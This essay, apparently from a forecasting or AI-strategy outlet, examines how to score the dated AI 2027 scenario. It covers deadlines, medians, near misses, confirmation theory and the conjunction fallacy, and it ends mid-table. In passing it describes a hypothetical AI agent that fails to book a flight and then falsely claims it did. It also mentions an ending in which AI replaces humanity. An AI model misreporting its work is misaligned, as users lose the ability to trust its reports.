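A date doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether the event has happened. The AI company Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an AI safety researcher first had to define "powerful AI" precisely enough to tell whether the prediction came true. The researcher then gave the prediction about a 6% chance and wished Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps.

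Even a careful definition of an event may not settle exactly when it happened. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who climb through it were certainly inside it at some point, but they can't say which step took them in. Similarly, people may disagree about the year AGI arrived, even once it clearly has.

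### Early and late deadlines

If the event is clear enough, we can calculate what a deadline adds. Suppose the event is an AI that can do all of a company's programming. Under one worldview, the median wait is 2 years, meaning there is an even chance that the event happens within 2 years. Under a rival worldview, the median wait is 10 years. For simplicity, assume that under each worldview the yearly chance of the event stays constant until it happens. That chance is about 29% under the first worldview and 6.7% under the rival.

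The probability that we are still waiting then halves every 2 years under the worldview and every 10 years under the rival. After *t* years it is

2^(−*t*/2) under the worldview and 2^(−*t*/10) under the rival

At year 2 these come to 0.5 and 0.871. The event therefore has a 50% chance of happening within two years under the worldview and a 12.9% chance under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.129 = 3.9 for a hit and 0.5 / 0.871 = 0.57 for a miss. The table repeats this calculation for later deadlines, and its last two columns give the new credence of a reader who started at 10%.

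| Deadline | Chance of a hit under the worldview and the rival | Likelihood ratio of a hit | Likelihood ratio of a miss | Credence after a hit | Credence after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 50% and 13% | 3.9 | 0.57 | 30% | 6.0% |
| Year 5 | 82% and 29% | 2.8 | 0.25 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Year 10 | 97% and 50% | 1.9 | 0.06 | 18% | 0.7% |
| Year 20 | 99.9% and 75% | 1.3 | 0.004 | 13% | 0.04% |

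An earlier deadline makes a hit stronger evidence and a miss weaker evidence. As the deadline moves later, the event becomes almost certain to meet it under both views, so the likelihood ratio for a hit falls towards 1. A prediction with no date is the limiting case. If both views predict that the event will happen eventually, learning only that it happened at some point doesn't help us decide between them.

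The exception is a rival hypothesis under which the event may never happen. If the rival gives "never" a probability of one half, an eventual hit favors the undated prediction by 2 to 1. But the undated prediction has no deadline, so its supporters can wait for a hit without ever recording a miss. By conservation of expected evidence, each year without the event should still count slightly against the prediction.

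Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used both kinds of deadline in early 2025. In a statement that Forethought reproduces, he expected AI resembling a country of geniuses in a datacenter "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". A hit on the early date would be impressive, but a miss would count little against him because he said only "possibly". He was almost certain about 2030, so missing that date would count heavily against him and meeting it would be less impressive.

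Someone who can check only once should choose a date between the two-year and twenty-year deadlines. For a reader at 10%, a deadline around year 7 yields the most expected information, 0.080 bits, compared with 0.049 bits at two years and 0.038 at twenty.

The constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, and it understates how much a delay should count against many worldviews. Someone who extrapolates a steady trend will usually expect the event within a narrower window. If the worldview's median stayed at 2 years but its probability for the event by year 3 were 90%, a miss at year 3 would have a ratio of 0.12 instead of 0.44.

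### What the date in a scenario stands for

In this example we knew each view's median, but a scenario gives only a date. That date may be its authors' most likely year (the mode), their even-odds year (the median), or a fast case that they consider possible but wouldn't bet on.

The mode, or most likely year, gives little information. If the yearly chance is constant, the first year is always the most likely, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened in any earlier one. The worldview and the rival in the example therefore have the same mode, although their medians are eight years apart.

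In real AI forecasts, the yearly probabilities usually rise to a peak and then trail off over decades, so the median is later than the mode. Ord describes the forecast that Kokotajlo had published by early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

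The date in *AI 2027* has meant more than one of these things. In an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland explained that the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication it was only the mode, but moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, the median for AGI at publication was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Lifland has also described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he gave about a 20% chance to events moving at least that fast.

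Suppose the year ends and the event hasn't happened. The table is for a reader who finds the worldview and its rival equally believable, and it assumes the event had a 5% chance of happening by that date if the rival is right.

| What the date means | Chance by that date under the worldview | Credence after a miss | Credence after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain deadline | 90% | 10% | 95% |
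| Median | 50% | 34% | 91% |
| Mode, with a long tail after it | 27% | 43% | 84% |
| Fast case, 80th percentile | 20% | 46% | 80% |

After a miss, a reader would lose nearly all confidence in someone who had called the date near-certain, but very little in someone who had offered it as a fast case. The 27% in the third row comes from Kokotajlo's forecast, and other forecasts with the same mode could have a much higher or lower figure. A reader who knows only that 2027 was the mode still has to find out how much probability the forecast put on the event happening by the end of that year.

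Newspapers have confused these readings. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others compared the scenario's old mode with newer figures based on medians, which exaggerated how much later the forecasts had become. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The most likely year moved less, and Lifland told Filan that it was still around 2028 or 2029.

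Choosing the most likely outcome for each month doesn't produce the most likely overall course of events. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, although it has about a two in three chance of happening at least once over three years, so the story will be too normal. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably erred in this direction, and that the team might have done better to include more strange events at random, even though critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

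### Did the title cost credibility?

Most readers know the scenario by its title, which includes the year but not the qualifications. One longtime writer on AI risk objected that this would attract attention at first but hurt credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had complained before the launch. The team had surveyed its members on possible titles, and his own first choice, *What 2027 Looks Like*, also included the year. In hindsight, he thought only his third choice, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better.

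Defenders of the title said that it summed up the story and drew more attention than a vaguer one would have. One of them doubted that the year mattered much, arguing that nobody will hold the title against the authors if AI has plainly stopped being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that calling the story *AI 2029* wouldn't have spared them criticism if it hasn't.

Lifland was more ambivalent when he spoke to Filan. The title had made people focus on the date more than the team anticipated, and some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He still thought many people had rightly begun to take seriously the possibility that AGI could arrive quickly. Ord is more worried. He writes that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", though academics may hope they will hear it as a median. He expects some of them to dismiss the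 scenario's authors, and perhaps the wider community concerned about AI risk, when 2027 comes.

The title doesn't change how much evidence a miss provides. A reader who treats 2027 as a promise is judging a forecast that nobody made. However, critics can fairly object that on the day of publication the year was in the title while the later medians were in a footnote, and that Kokotajlo and colleagues added a clarification to the front page only in November 2025. The title will probably make them somewhat less credible to people who never saw the footnote or the clarification.

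The footnote also limits how much credit the authors could claim if they turned out to be right. Under the table's assumptions, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 10 if the date was a median and 4 if it was a fast case. If the authors want a miss to count as the failure of a 20% prediction, they can't claim the credit for a successful 50% prediction when they get a hit.

### What a near miss is worth

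People may judge a wrong prediction less harshly than Ord fears, at least if it was bold and came close. Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen found in 2000 that people testing a hypothesis gave it more credit for correctly predicting a rare outcome than a common one. In *When Wrong Predictions Provide More Support Than Right Ones*, McKenzie and Marsha Amin (2002) then asked whether a bold prediction could persuade people even when it failed.

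In their first experiment, 105 students in San Diego read about two classmates who each claimed to be good at predicting events. One said the next person to enter the room would be under 6 feet 8 inches tall, and the other said over. The person who came in was 6 feet 7. Among students who didn't have to explain their choice, 56% picked the classmate who made the bold, wrong prediction as the better predictor. Almost 40% did so when they also had to give a reason, and nearly all of them mentioned how rare such tall people are. Other students read the same story with 5 feet 8 as the dividing line and 5 feet 7 as the actual height. The miss was just as narrow, but few of them preferred the classmate who got it wrong.

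The second experiment asked 113 students which of two theories of earthquakes was more likely to be true. One theory predicted that the day's earthquake would be larger than magnitude 6.0, in a place where only one earthquake in a thousand is that large. The other predicted a smaller one. The earthquake measured 5.9, so the first theory's prediction was wrong, but 54% of the students who didn't have to explain their answer still chose it. Among those who did have to explain, 43% chose it. Again, relatively few students chose the theory that had been wrong when the dividing line was at an ordinary magnitude.

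McKenzie and Amin showed that this apparent mistake can be rational. They treated each theory's prediction as a bell curve over possible magnitudes. If both theories were equally believable beforehand, the one whose curve is higher at the magnitude that occurred is better supported. In their example, the timid theory gives a probability of about 98% that the earthquake will be smaller than 6.0, while the bold theory gives a probability of only about 69% that it will be larger.

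Putting numbers on the scale makes the result easier to see. If both curves have a standard deviation of one magnitude, the timid curve is centred on about 4.0 and the bold one on about 6.5. An earthquake of 5.9 is then 0.6 standard deviations from the bold theory's centre and 1.9 from the timid theory's. The ratio of the two heights is

exp((1.9² − 0.6²) / 2) = exp(1.625) ≈ 5.1

so the earthquake favours the theory that got it wrong by about 5 to 1. The curves cross at 5.25. Any magnitude between 5.25 and 6.0 refutes what the bold theory's supporters said, yet makes the theory more credible. An everyday tremor of magnitude 2.0, on the other hand, would favour the timid theory by more than 3,000 to 1.

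The proof assumes that the predictions are matters of probability, which is how 79% of a separate group of 75 people preferred to interpret them. It also assumes that the timid forecaster is more confident than the bold one, or that the bold forecaster's curve is narrower. If the curves have the same width and both forecasters are 69% confident, the curves cross at 6.0, and the correct prediction is favored. McKenzie and Amin tested the assumption about confidence in a third experiment, with 126 people and the story about height. Of those who read the version with the very tall person, 52% thought the timid classmate was more confident, 17% thought the bold one was, and the rest chose neither. The researchers claimed only that their students' answers could make sense, not that the students had reasoned this way.

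The bold theory also gains from a near miss only if someone measured the earthquake's magnitude, because we need to know how close the prediction was. If we learned only that the magnitude was below 6.0, the evidence would favor the timid theory by 0.98 / 0.31, or about 3 to 1.

The same reasoning explains an earlier finding by the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster. Two judges estimated US federal spending on education in 1987, one at $20–40 billion and the other at $18–20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, yet most people preferred the second judge, whose range missed it. McKenzie and Amin noted that the ranges people give contain the truth less than half the time, and assumed that each judge was about 42% confident. If each estimate is modeled as a bell curve with that confidence, the narrow one gives the true figure about 1.7 times the probability density that the wide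 one does. If the judges had been 98% confident, the wide estimate would have given it the higher density.

For a dated scenario, the equivalent of measuring the earthquake is recording when the event happened, instead of only whether it met the deadline. In the example with medians of 2 and 10 years, the worldview gives the event five times the rival's chance of happening at any moment, as long as it hasn't happened already. To get the likelihood ratio for an arrival at time *t*, we multiply this by the ratio for having waited that long:

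5 × 2^(−0.4*t*)

An event that happens after two and a half years misses a two-year deadline, but its likelihood ratio of 2.5 still raises a reader's credence in the worldview from 10% to 22%. The ratio falls to 1 at about 5.8 years, and any later arrival favours the rival. An event at year 10 has a ratio of 0.31, even though a hit "by year 10" counted in favour of the worldview in the first table. Scoring only hits and misses gives too little credit to predictions that come true slightly late and too much to those with generous deadlines.

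Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* may need this kind of scoring, since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, many of the scenario's events would happen later than predicted, but still much sooner than a rival who expected slow progress had predicted.

### When "right but early" becomes an excuse

Forecasters know that people can forgive a prediction for coming true late, and they take advantage of this. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert predictions for decades, catalogued how experts defended their beliefs after a forecast failed. CXO Advisory's summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* lists three of these defences: the expert was off on timing, it was a close call, or it was bad luck.

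Any of these can be true, but experts don't apply them evenly. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) examines how professional observers of world politics reacted to claims that history had nearly gone another way. They rejected claims that undermined their preferred account of the past but welcomed others. This tendency was strongest among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity. Someone who reasons this way will gain confidence from near misses by their own side and lose none from near misses by their rivals.

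A believer can keep postponing the date without contradicting themselves. Their worldview gives the event a constant yearly chance, so the median wait from today is always 2 years, however long they have already waited. They can say "probably within two more years" in year 2, year 6 and year 20. But their confidence in the worldview should fall. Every two and a half years without the event halves the odds that the worldview is right, so a person who began at 90% should be at 69% after 5 years, 36% after 10 and 12% after 15.

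A published record makes such a person easier to catch, because a forecaster who was making excuses would keep the predicted wait the same. The AI Futures Project's compiled history shows Kokotajlo's median for AGI about ten years away in late 2020, about three years away in April 2025, and about five years away in January 2026. He shortened the wait for most of that time, then lengthened it when progress was slower than he had expected.

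The best protection is to decide how to score lateness before the date arrives. The forecaster can write down the probability of the event by each of several dates, and a critic can do the same for the rival view. Those numbers fix the likelihood ratio for every possible delay, so neither side can adjust it afterwards. If the forecaster offers only one date, they can at least say whether it's a median and how late the event can be before they count it against their worldview.

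*Consider chilling out in 2028* similarly asks people who worry about AI catastrophe to agree now that they will seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation feels basically as it does today. Its author admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", but the size of the update depends on that definition. Someone with Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 thought it likely that AGI wouldn't exist by 2028, so its absence should change their mind only a little. But they also expected AI to advance a great deal by then. If it hadn't, that would be a much more serious failure of the forecast than a late AGI.

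## If the early events happen, what does that say about the later ones?

The chapters of *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend trends that were already visible when it came out. In the 2027 chapters, AI takes over AI research, which would change the world. If the early chapters turn out roughly right, the whole story becomes more probable, even if they are no evidence about the later chapters. Readers will be tempted to believe the later chapters more too. That can be sound reasoning, but the higher probability of the whole story isn't enough to justify it.

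### Using up a story

Suppose someone predicts that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row. The prediction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming true. If the first five tosses land heads, that chance rises to 1 in 32, because only five more heads are needed. The whole prediction is now 32 times as likely, but each remaining toss still has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The same thing happens with any story in two parts. Write A for the first part and B for the second. Beforehand, the probability of the whole story is

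P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Once A has happened, the probability of the whole story rises from P(A and B) to P(B|A), which is an increase by a factor of 1 / P(A), whatever B is. If someone added an alien landing to the end of *AI 2027*, every correct prediction about datacenters would make the longer story more probable too. Gemes (1998), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, calls this the problem of selective confirmation. Support for one theory shouldn't automatically become support for that theory joined to any other claim.

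A story can become more probable while its untested part becomes less probable. Gemes (2007), in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, imagines a mother waiting to hear whether her daughters, Laura and Sophie, have passed the bar exam. Her secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. If each daughter independently had an even chance of passing, the secretary's report rules out one of four equally likely outcomes, Laura failing and Sophie passing. The probability that both passed rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability that Sophie passed falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

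Gemes says that evidence "content-cuts" a hypothesis when it entails part of what the hypothesis claims, leaving less that could still be wrong. Evidence gives inductive support only if it also makes the untested parts more probable. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first of two dice will come up even and the second odd. Learning that the first die shows a six raises the hypothesis's probability from 1/4 to 1/2, entirely by content-cutting. If we also learn that the second die shows a one, a three or a six, the chance that it is odd rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is inductive support. People usually want inductive support. Gemes asks "why should we care about confirmation?" if confirming a theory did nothing for its claims about the future.

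### When early hits carry over

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the coin has two heads, and that otherwise it is fair. Before any tosses, the chance of heads on a given toss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. If the first five tosses all land heads, the likelihood ratio is 32, because that result is certain with a two-headed coin and has a 1 in 32 chance with a fair one. The odds that the coin has two heads rise from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of 78%. The chance of heads on the sixth toss is now 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 89%.

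The early tosses don't influence the later ones. They carry information about them because all the tosses have a common cause, the make of the coin. If H is the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, then

change in P(next head) = change in credence in H × (P(next head|H) − P(next head|not H))

Here that is 0.68 × 0.5, or 34 percentage points. This calculation works whenever the early events affect the probability of a later one only through H. In that case, they change the later event's probability only if they change our credence in H and H affects that probability.

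Popper and his collaborator David Miller denied that evidence ever gives inductive support. In a two-page paper, Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, split a hypothesis h into two claims that together are equivalent to it, "h or e" and "h or not e", where e is the evidence. The evidence entails "h or e". The other claim amounts to "if e, then h", and learning e changes its probability by

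P(h or not e|e) − P(h or not e) = −(1 − P(h|e)) × (1 − P(e))

This is negative unless e was already certain or makes h certain. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence supports only the part of a hypothesis that it entails, and counts against the rest.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, as the coin that may have two heads shows. Let h be heads on all ten tosses and e be heads on the first five. Once the first five land heads, the probability of the claim "if the first five are heads, all ten are" falls from 97% to 79%. It started so high only because any tails among the first five would have made the claim true. The probability that tosses six to ten all land heads rises from 13% to 79%, and someone who has just seen five heads wants to know about those tosses.

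Gemes therefore rejects the way Popper and Miller divide up a hypothesis. On his account, "the first toss is heads or the second is tails" follows from "both tosses are heads" but isn't part of its content, because "the first toss is heads" also follows and is a stronger claim that mentions only one toss. "If e, then h" fails the same test. The other half of the division, "h or e", also has a problem. Some expositions describe its rise in probability as deductive support for h, but Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that "h or e" becomes more probable even when the evidence contradicts h. If that rise counted as support, evidence that refutes a hypothesis would also support it.

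### A coin that changes halfway

In a third case, a magician tosses a coin that everyone agrees is fair. There is a 10% chance that after the fifth toss the magician will secretly swap it for a two-headed one. Five heads in a row has a 1 in 32 chance whether or not the magician plans a swap, so seeing it leaves the chance of a swap at 10% and the chance of heads on the sixth toss at 55%. The sixth toss is the first that gives evidence about the swap. Heads would raise the chance of a swap to 18%, and tails would rule it out.

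| The coin | Ten heads in a row, before any toss | Ten heads in a row, after five heads | Sixth toss heads, before any toss | Sixth toss heads, after five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% chance of two heads from the start | 10.1% | 78.7% | 55% | 89% |
| 10% chance of a swap after toss five | 0.4% | 12.8% | 55% | 55% |

The probability of ten heads rose 32-fold in both cases where we learned nothing about the next toss from the early ones, and less than eightfold in the case where we learned a great deal. So the rise in a whole scenario's probability is a poor guide to whether we should trust its later predictions. We should instead consider the later events on their own, and compare how probable they were before the early events with how probable they are now.

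The wording of a story doesn't show which coin it resembles. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with a puzzle about emeralds, and Gemes gives a small version of it. We have three emeralds and have looked at two, both green. A stone is "grue" if it is one of those two and green, or if it is any other stone and blue. The two we have seen are therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that the third stone is green and the second that it is blue. Gemes concludes that no purely formal rule can determine which generalisation the evidence supports. We need some view of how the world works, and in particular of whether whatever produced the early events will also produce the later ones.

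### Is AI 2027 one story or two?

In *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman compared an "explosive" view of AI with an "it's-complicated" one, and wrote that they "do not diverge in their predictions until the advent of 'strong AGI'". If so, the events we have seen so far don't help us judge which view is right, even where they match the AI 2027 scenario.

Lifland objected in the comments. Taken literally, the sentence meant that no evidence could separate the two views before strong AGI, yet Newman spent much of his post trying to interpret the evidence. Lifland expected a good deal of useful evidence before then, but thought people would need to interpret it carefully and run experiments to get more. He worried that they wouldn't update without obvious, conclusive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that the views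 do not diverge "much".

No amount of evidence will separate two views that give exactly the same probabilities, but if they differ even slightly, small pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent observations that each favour the explosive view by 1.2 to 1 would together favour it by about 6 to 1, raising a reader's probability for that view from 10% to 41%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Test scores tend to rise together, so ten of them may amount to little more than one observation.

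Another reader under the same post complained that *AI 2027* is "really two stories", one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and another in which AI quickly goes from doing well on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) to taking over most office work. The reader saw no reason why the first should lead to the second, since jobs are full of tedious obstacles that AI showed no sign of overcoming. They also thought the scenario treated self-improvement as a switch that solves everything.

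This fairly describes where most of the early evidence comes from, but it overstates the break. In the scenario, AI is already speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 50% in early 2026, so the coin becomes gradually more biased. A reader could in principle detect that before 2027, but they would have to measure the speed-up itself, not just check whether a datacenter opened on schedule. Newman called this speed-up the most important component of the forecast. Lifland agreed that it was reasonable to bring up, but warned that nobody can observe it directly, so the figures for it are educated guesses.

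Kokotajlo's own record has the same gap. *What 2026 Looks Like*, the 2021 scenario that earned him much of his reputation, was supposed to continue through AGI and superintelligence. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he said he "chickened out" when he got to 2027, because the automation loop was starting to take off and there was too much uncertainty. The scenario's successes are therefore good evidence that he can extrapolate AI trends. They are much weaker evidence that he understands what happens when AI automates its own development, because he published no predictions about it that could have failed.

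Early hits can still raise the probability of an explosion, by lowering the probability of views that predicted neither the early events nor the explosion. Suppose a reader gives 50% to AI progress stalling soon, 40% to steady progress without an explosion, and 10% to steady progress followed by one. The early events have a probability of 0.2 if progress stalls and 0.8 otherwise. If they happen, the reader's credences become 20%, 64% and 16%. An explosion has gained 6 points, but steady progress without one is still four times as likely. More hits of this kind would eventually push the probability of a stall close to zero, but an explosion still couldn't get above 20%, because the hits don't change that four-to-one ratio.

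### What both sides expected

The best evidence of how far the two views overlap comes from people who hold them. *AI as Normal Technology* came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, to set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

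They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything those humans do faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Before then, they expected AI to speed up research but not dramatically, because when it automates one part, another part will limit overall progress. All five also agreed that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

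Both sides thought AI might beat expert humans on all the capability benchmarks in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports by 2027 or 2028. But nobody on either side would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't get lost on the airline's website and then falsely claim to have booked the flight.

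Record test scores are therefore weak evidence for the explosive view, and clumsy agents are weak evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned their sympathisers about the same mistake. In a guide to their thesis in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who had moved towards it because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. The thesis is mainly about how slowly society puts AI to use, and one underwhelming model is little evidence of that.

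Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 trying to find strongly held disagreements about the near term, and it surprised them all that they failed. Similarly, when a sceptic posted *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors replied that he agreed with most of them in the median case. One exception was the claim that AI still wouldn't be able to tell novel funny jokes, but that is a weak test of whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

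The agreement was also partly about dates. The scenario's authors accepted "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. The two sides' forecasts for the next few years now differ much more than when the essay came out, so 2027 should test them better than 2025 did.

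### Which early observations would tell them apart?

In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about how much a good benchmark score means. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model could fix the software problems in a benchmark better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also saw a gap between scores and usefulness but thought it was smaller, and they treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research.

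A reader can use this disagreement by waiting to see what follows a high score. Suppose both views give a 70% chance that AI masters a set of programming benchmarks by some date. If it does, a reader at 10% on the explosive view stays at 10%. Now suppose that, given mastery, the chance that AI is doing most of a software engineer's job within a year is 40% on the explosive view and 10% on the gradual one. If that happens too, the reader goes to 31%. If it doesn't, they drop to about 7%. (These probabilities are invented, but the first step is uninformative for any pair of views that agree about the scores.)

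Researchers have begun to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, including Narayanan and Newman, 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI does in practice, because they favour short, cheap, precisely specified tasks that a computer can grade. The paper proposes testing AI on real-world work as well, and reports a first experiment in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which a person had to fix. A single result like this is consistent with either view, but a series would show whether performance on messy work is catching up with performance on tidy tests.

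Other attempts to measure the gap between clean and messy work include simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls these odd experiments the best attempts so far, and ranks the nature of the gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

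Revenue is another candidate, since customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. Kokotajlo pointed out to Newman that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's predictions. Newman replied that revenue was crazily high for such a young technology but crazily low for one as capable as the benchmarks implied. Both can be right, because high revenue is strong evidence against a stall but is also compatible with a gradual view on which AI is as important as the internet.

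The speed of AI research is the most direct evidence about the explosion itself, but it is easy to misread. A reader of the joint essay asked what would follow if AI did 60–70% of research tasks by 2027 but people still had to supply the new ideas. Suppose AI did 70% of the work instantly and the other 30% took as long as before. Research would then go at most 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 times as fast, so even the threefold speed-up in *AI 2027* could happen while human ideas remained the bottleneck. At 90% the limit would be 10 times, and at 99% it would be 100 times. Nearly all of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which helps explain why the two views can look alike for so long.

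Whether the remaining human share keeps shrinking should distinguish the views sooner. Lifland told Newman that everyone agrees AI needs more than coding skills to automate AI research. Some people think automated coders could quickly help build AI with the other skills, or that a model good enough to automate coding would already be close to having them. On that view, once AI does nearly all the coding, choosing experiments and interpreting results should soon become easier to automate too. If people are still doing those jobs years later, that would be evidence against this view.

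Even full automation would leave open how fast AI would improve afterward and how far beyond human ability it could go. Lifland added that people also disagree about both. Erdil told Patel that he mainly disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether better AI could keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He thought the existing evidence didn't justify high confidence that it could. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data, among other things, to hold back self-improvement, but they have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Observers can therefore look for recursive self-improvement before superintelligence. This is also why evidence of AI-accelerated research gets so much attention. Many people revised their timelines after a report on it in November 2026, according to *Quickly,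 There's No Time*.

Critics can help by saying in advance what would change their minds. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* noted that Narayanan had said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. On the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to go further by imagining writing a rival scenario and saying when it would start to diverge from *AI 2027*. A reader could then set aside the events that both scenarios predict and compare them on the events where they differ.

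Erdil's predictions for 2027 show why this is worth doing. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, although his median for full automation is 2040. Someone who doubts that AI will improve much next year might take either achievement as a sign that Kokotajlo was right, but Erdil predicted both too.

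## Should an implausible scenario be dismissed before it is tested?

Checking a scenario's predictions takes years, and people publish far more scenarios than anyone can follow, so someone may want to reject a scenario as strange as *AI 2027* the day it comes out. The case for doing so starts with the conjunction rule, which is that several claims together are never more probable than any one of them.

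### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who found every step convincing should still bet eight to one against the story. If each step has a 60% chance, the whole story has a 0.6% chance.

A blogger who went through *AI 2027* passage by passage in August 2025 objected that the scenario depends on many different things each happening as predicted. If one of them happens differently or more slowly, the blogger wrote, the later events become far less likely, and if the dates turned out to be right anyway, it would be mostly luck.

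In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quantified the objection. He supposed that the scenario's darker ending, in which AI replaces humanity, depends on eight conditions, such as solving AI's unreliability. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The probability of all eight is then about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 26 billion.

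Marcus also based his low probabilities for the conditions on the industry's record. People in the industry had promised driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 they had promised that chatbots would stop fabricating within months. Both were late. He thought a team of forecasters should have taken that record into account.

Marcus argues that people find such an improbable story convincing because of its narrative technique. The scenario's AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, are each more impressive than the last, but he found no real explanation of how anyone would build the later ones. Instead, the story moves to politics and describes the President's advisers seeing an early version of Agent-3. Marcus thought the appendix on superhuman coding was much better argued, but he pointed out that only one of the three forecasts gave such coding as much as a 50% chance by 2027.

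### What detail does to people's estimates

Psychologists have good evidence that detail can make a story seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all ranked those two statements correctly.

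A plausible cause, like a plausible personality, can make a scenario seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey of men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., and only 29% of 90 students made the mistake. The age and the heart attack were just as likely as before, but Mr. G.'s age didn't help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

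In the experiments closest to scenario writing, participants made forecasts. In April 1982, 245 students in British Columbia estimated the chances of various events in 1983. One group put the chance of a flood in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. Another group put the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 3.1%.

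That July, Tversky and Kahneman ran the same kind of test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension.

| Who made the forecast | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
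|---|---|---|
| Students: a deadly flood | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake) |
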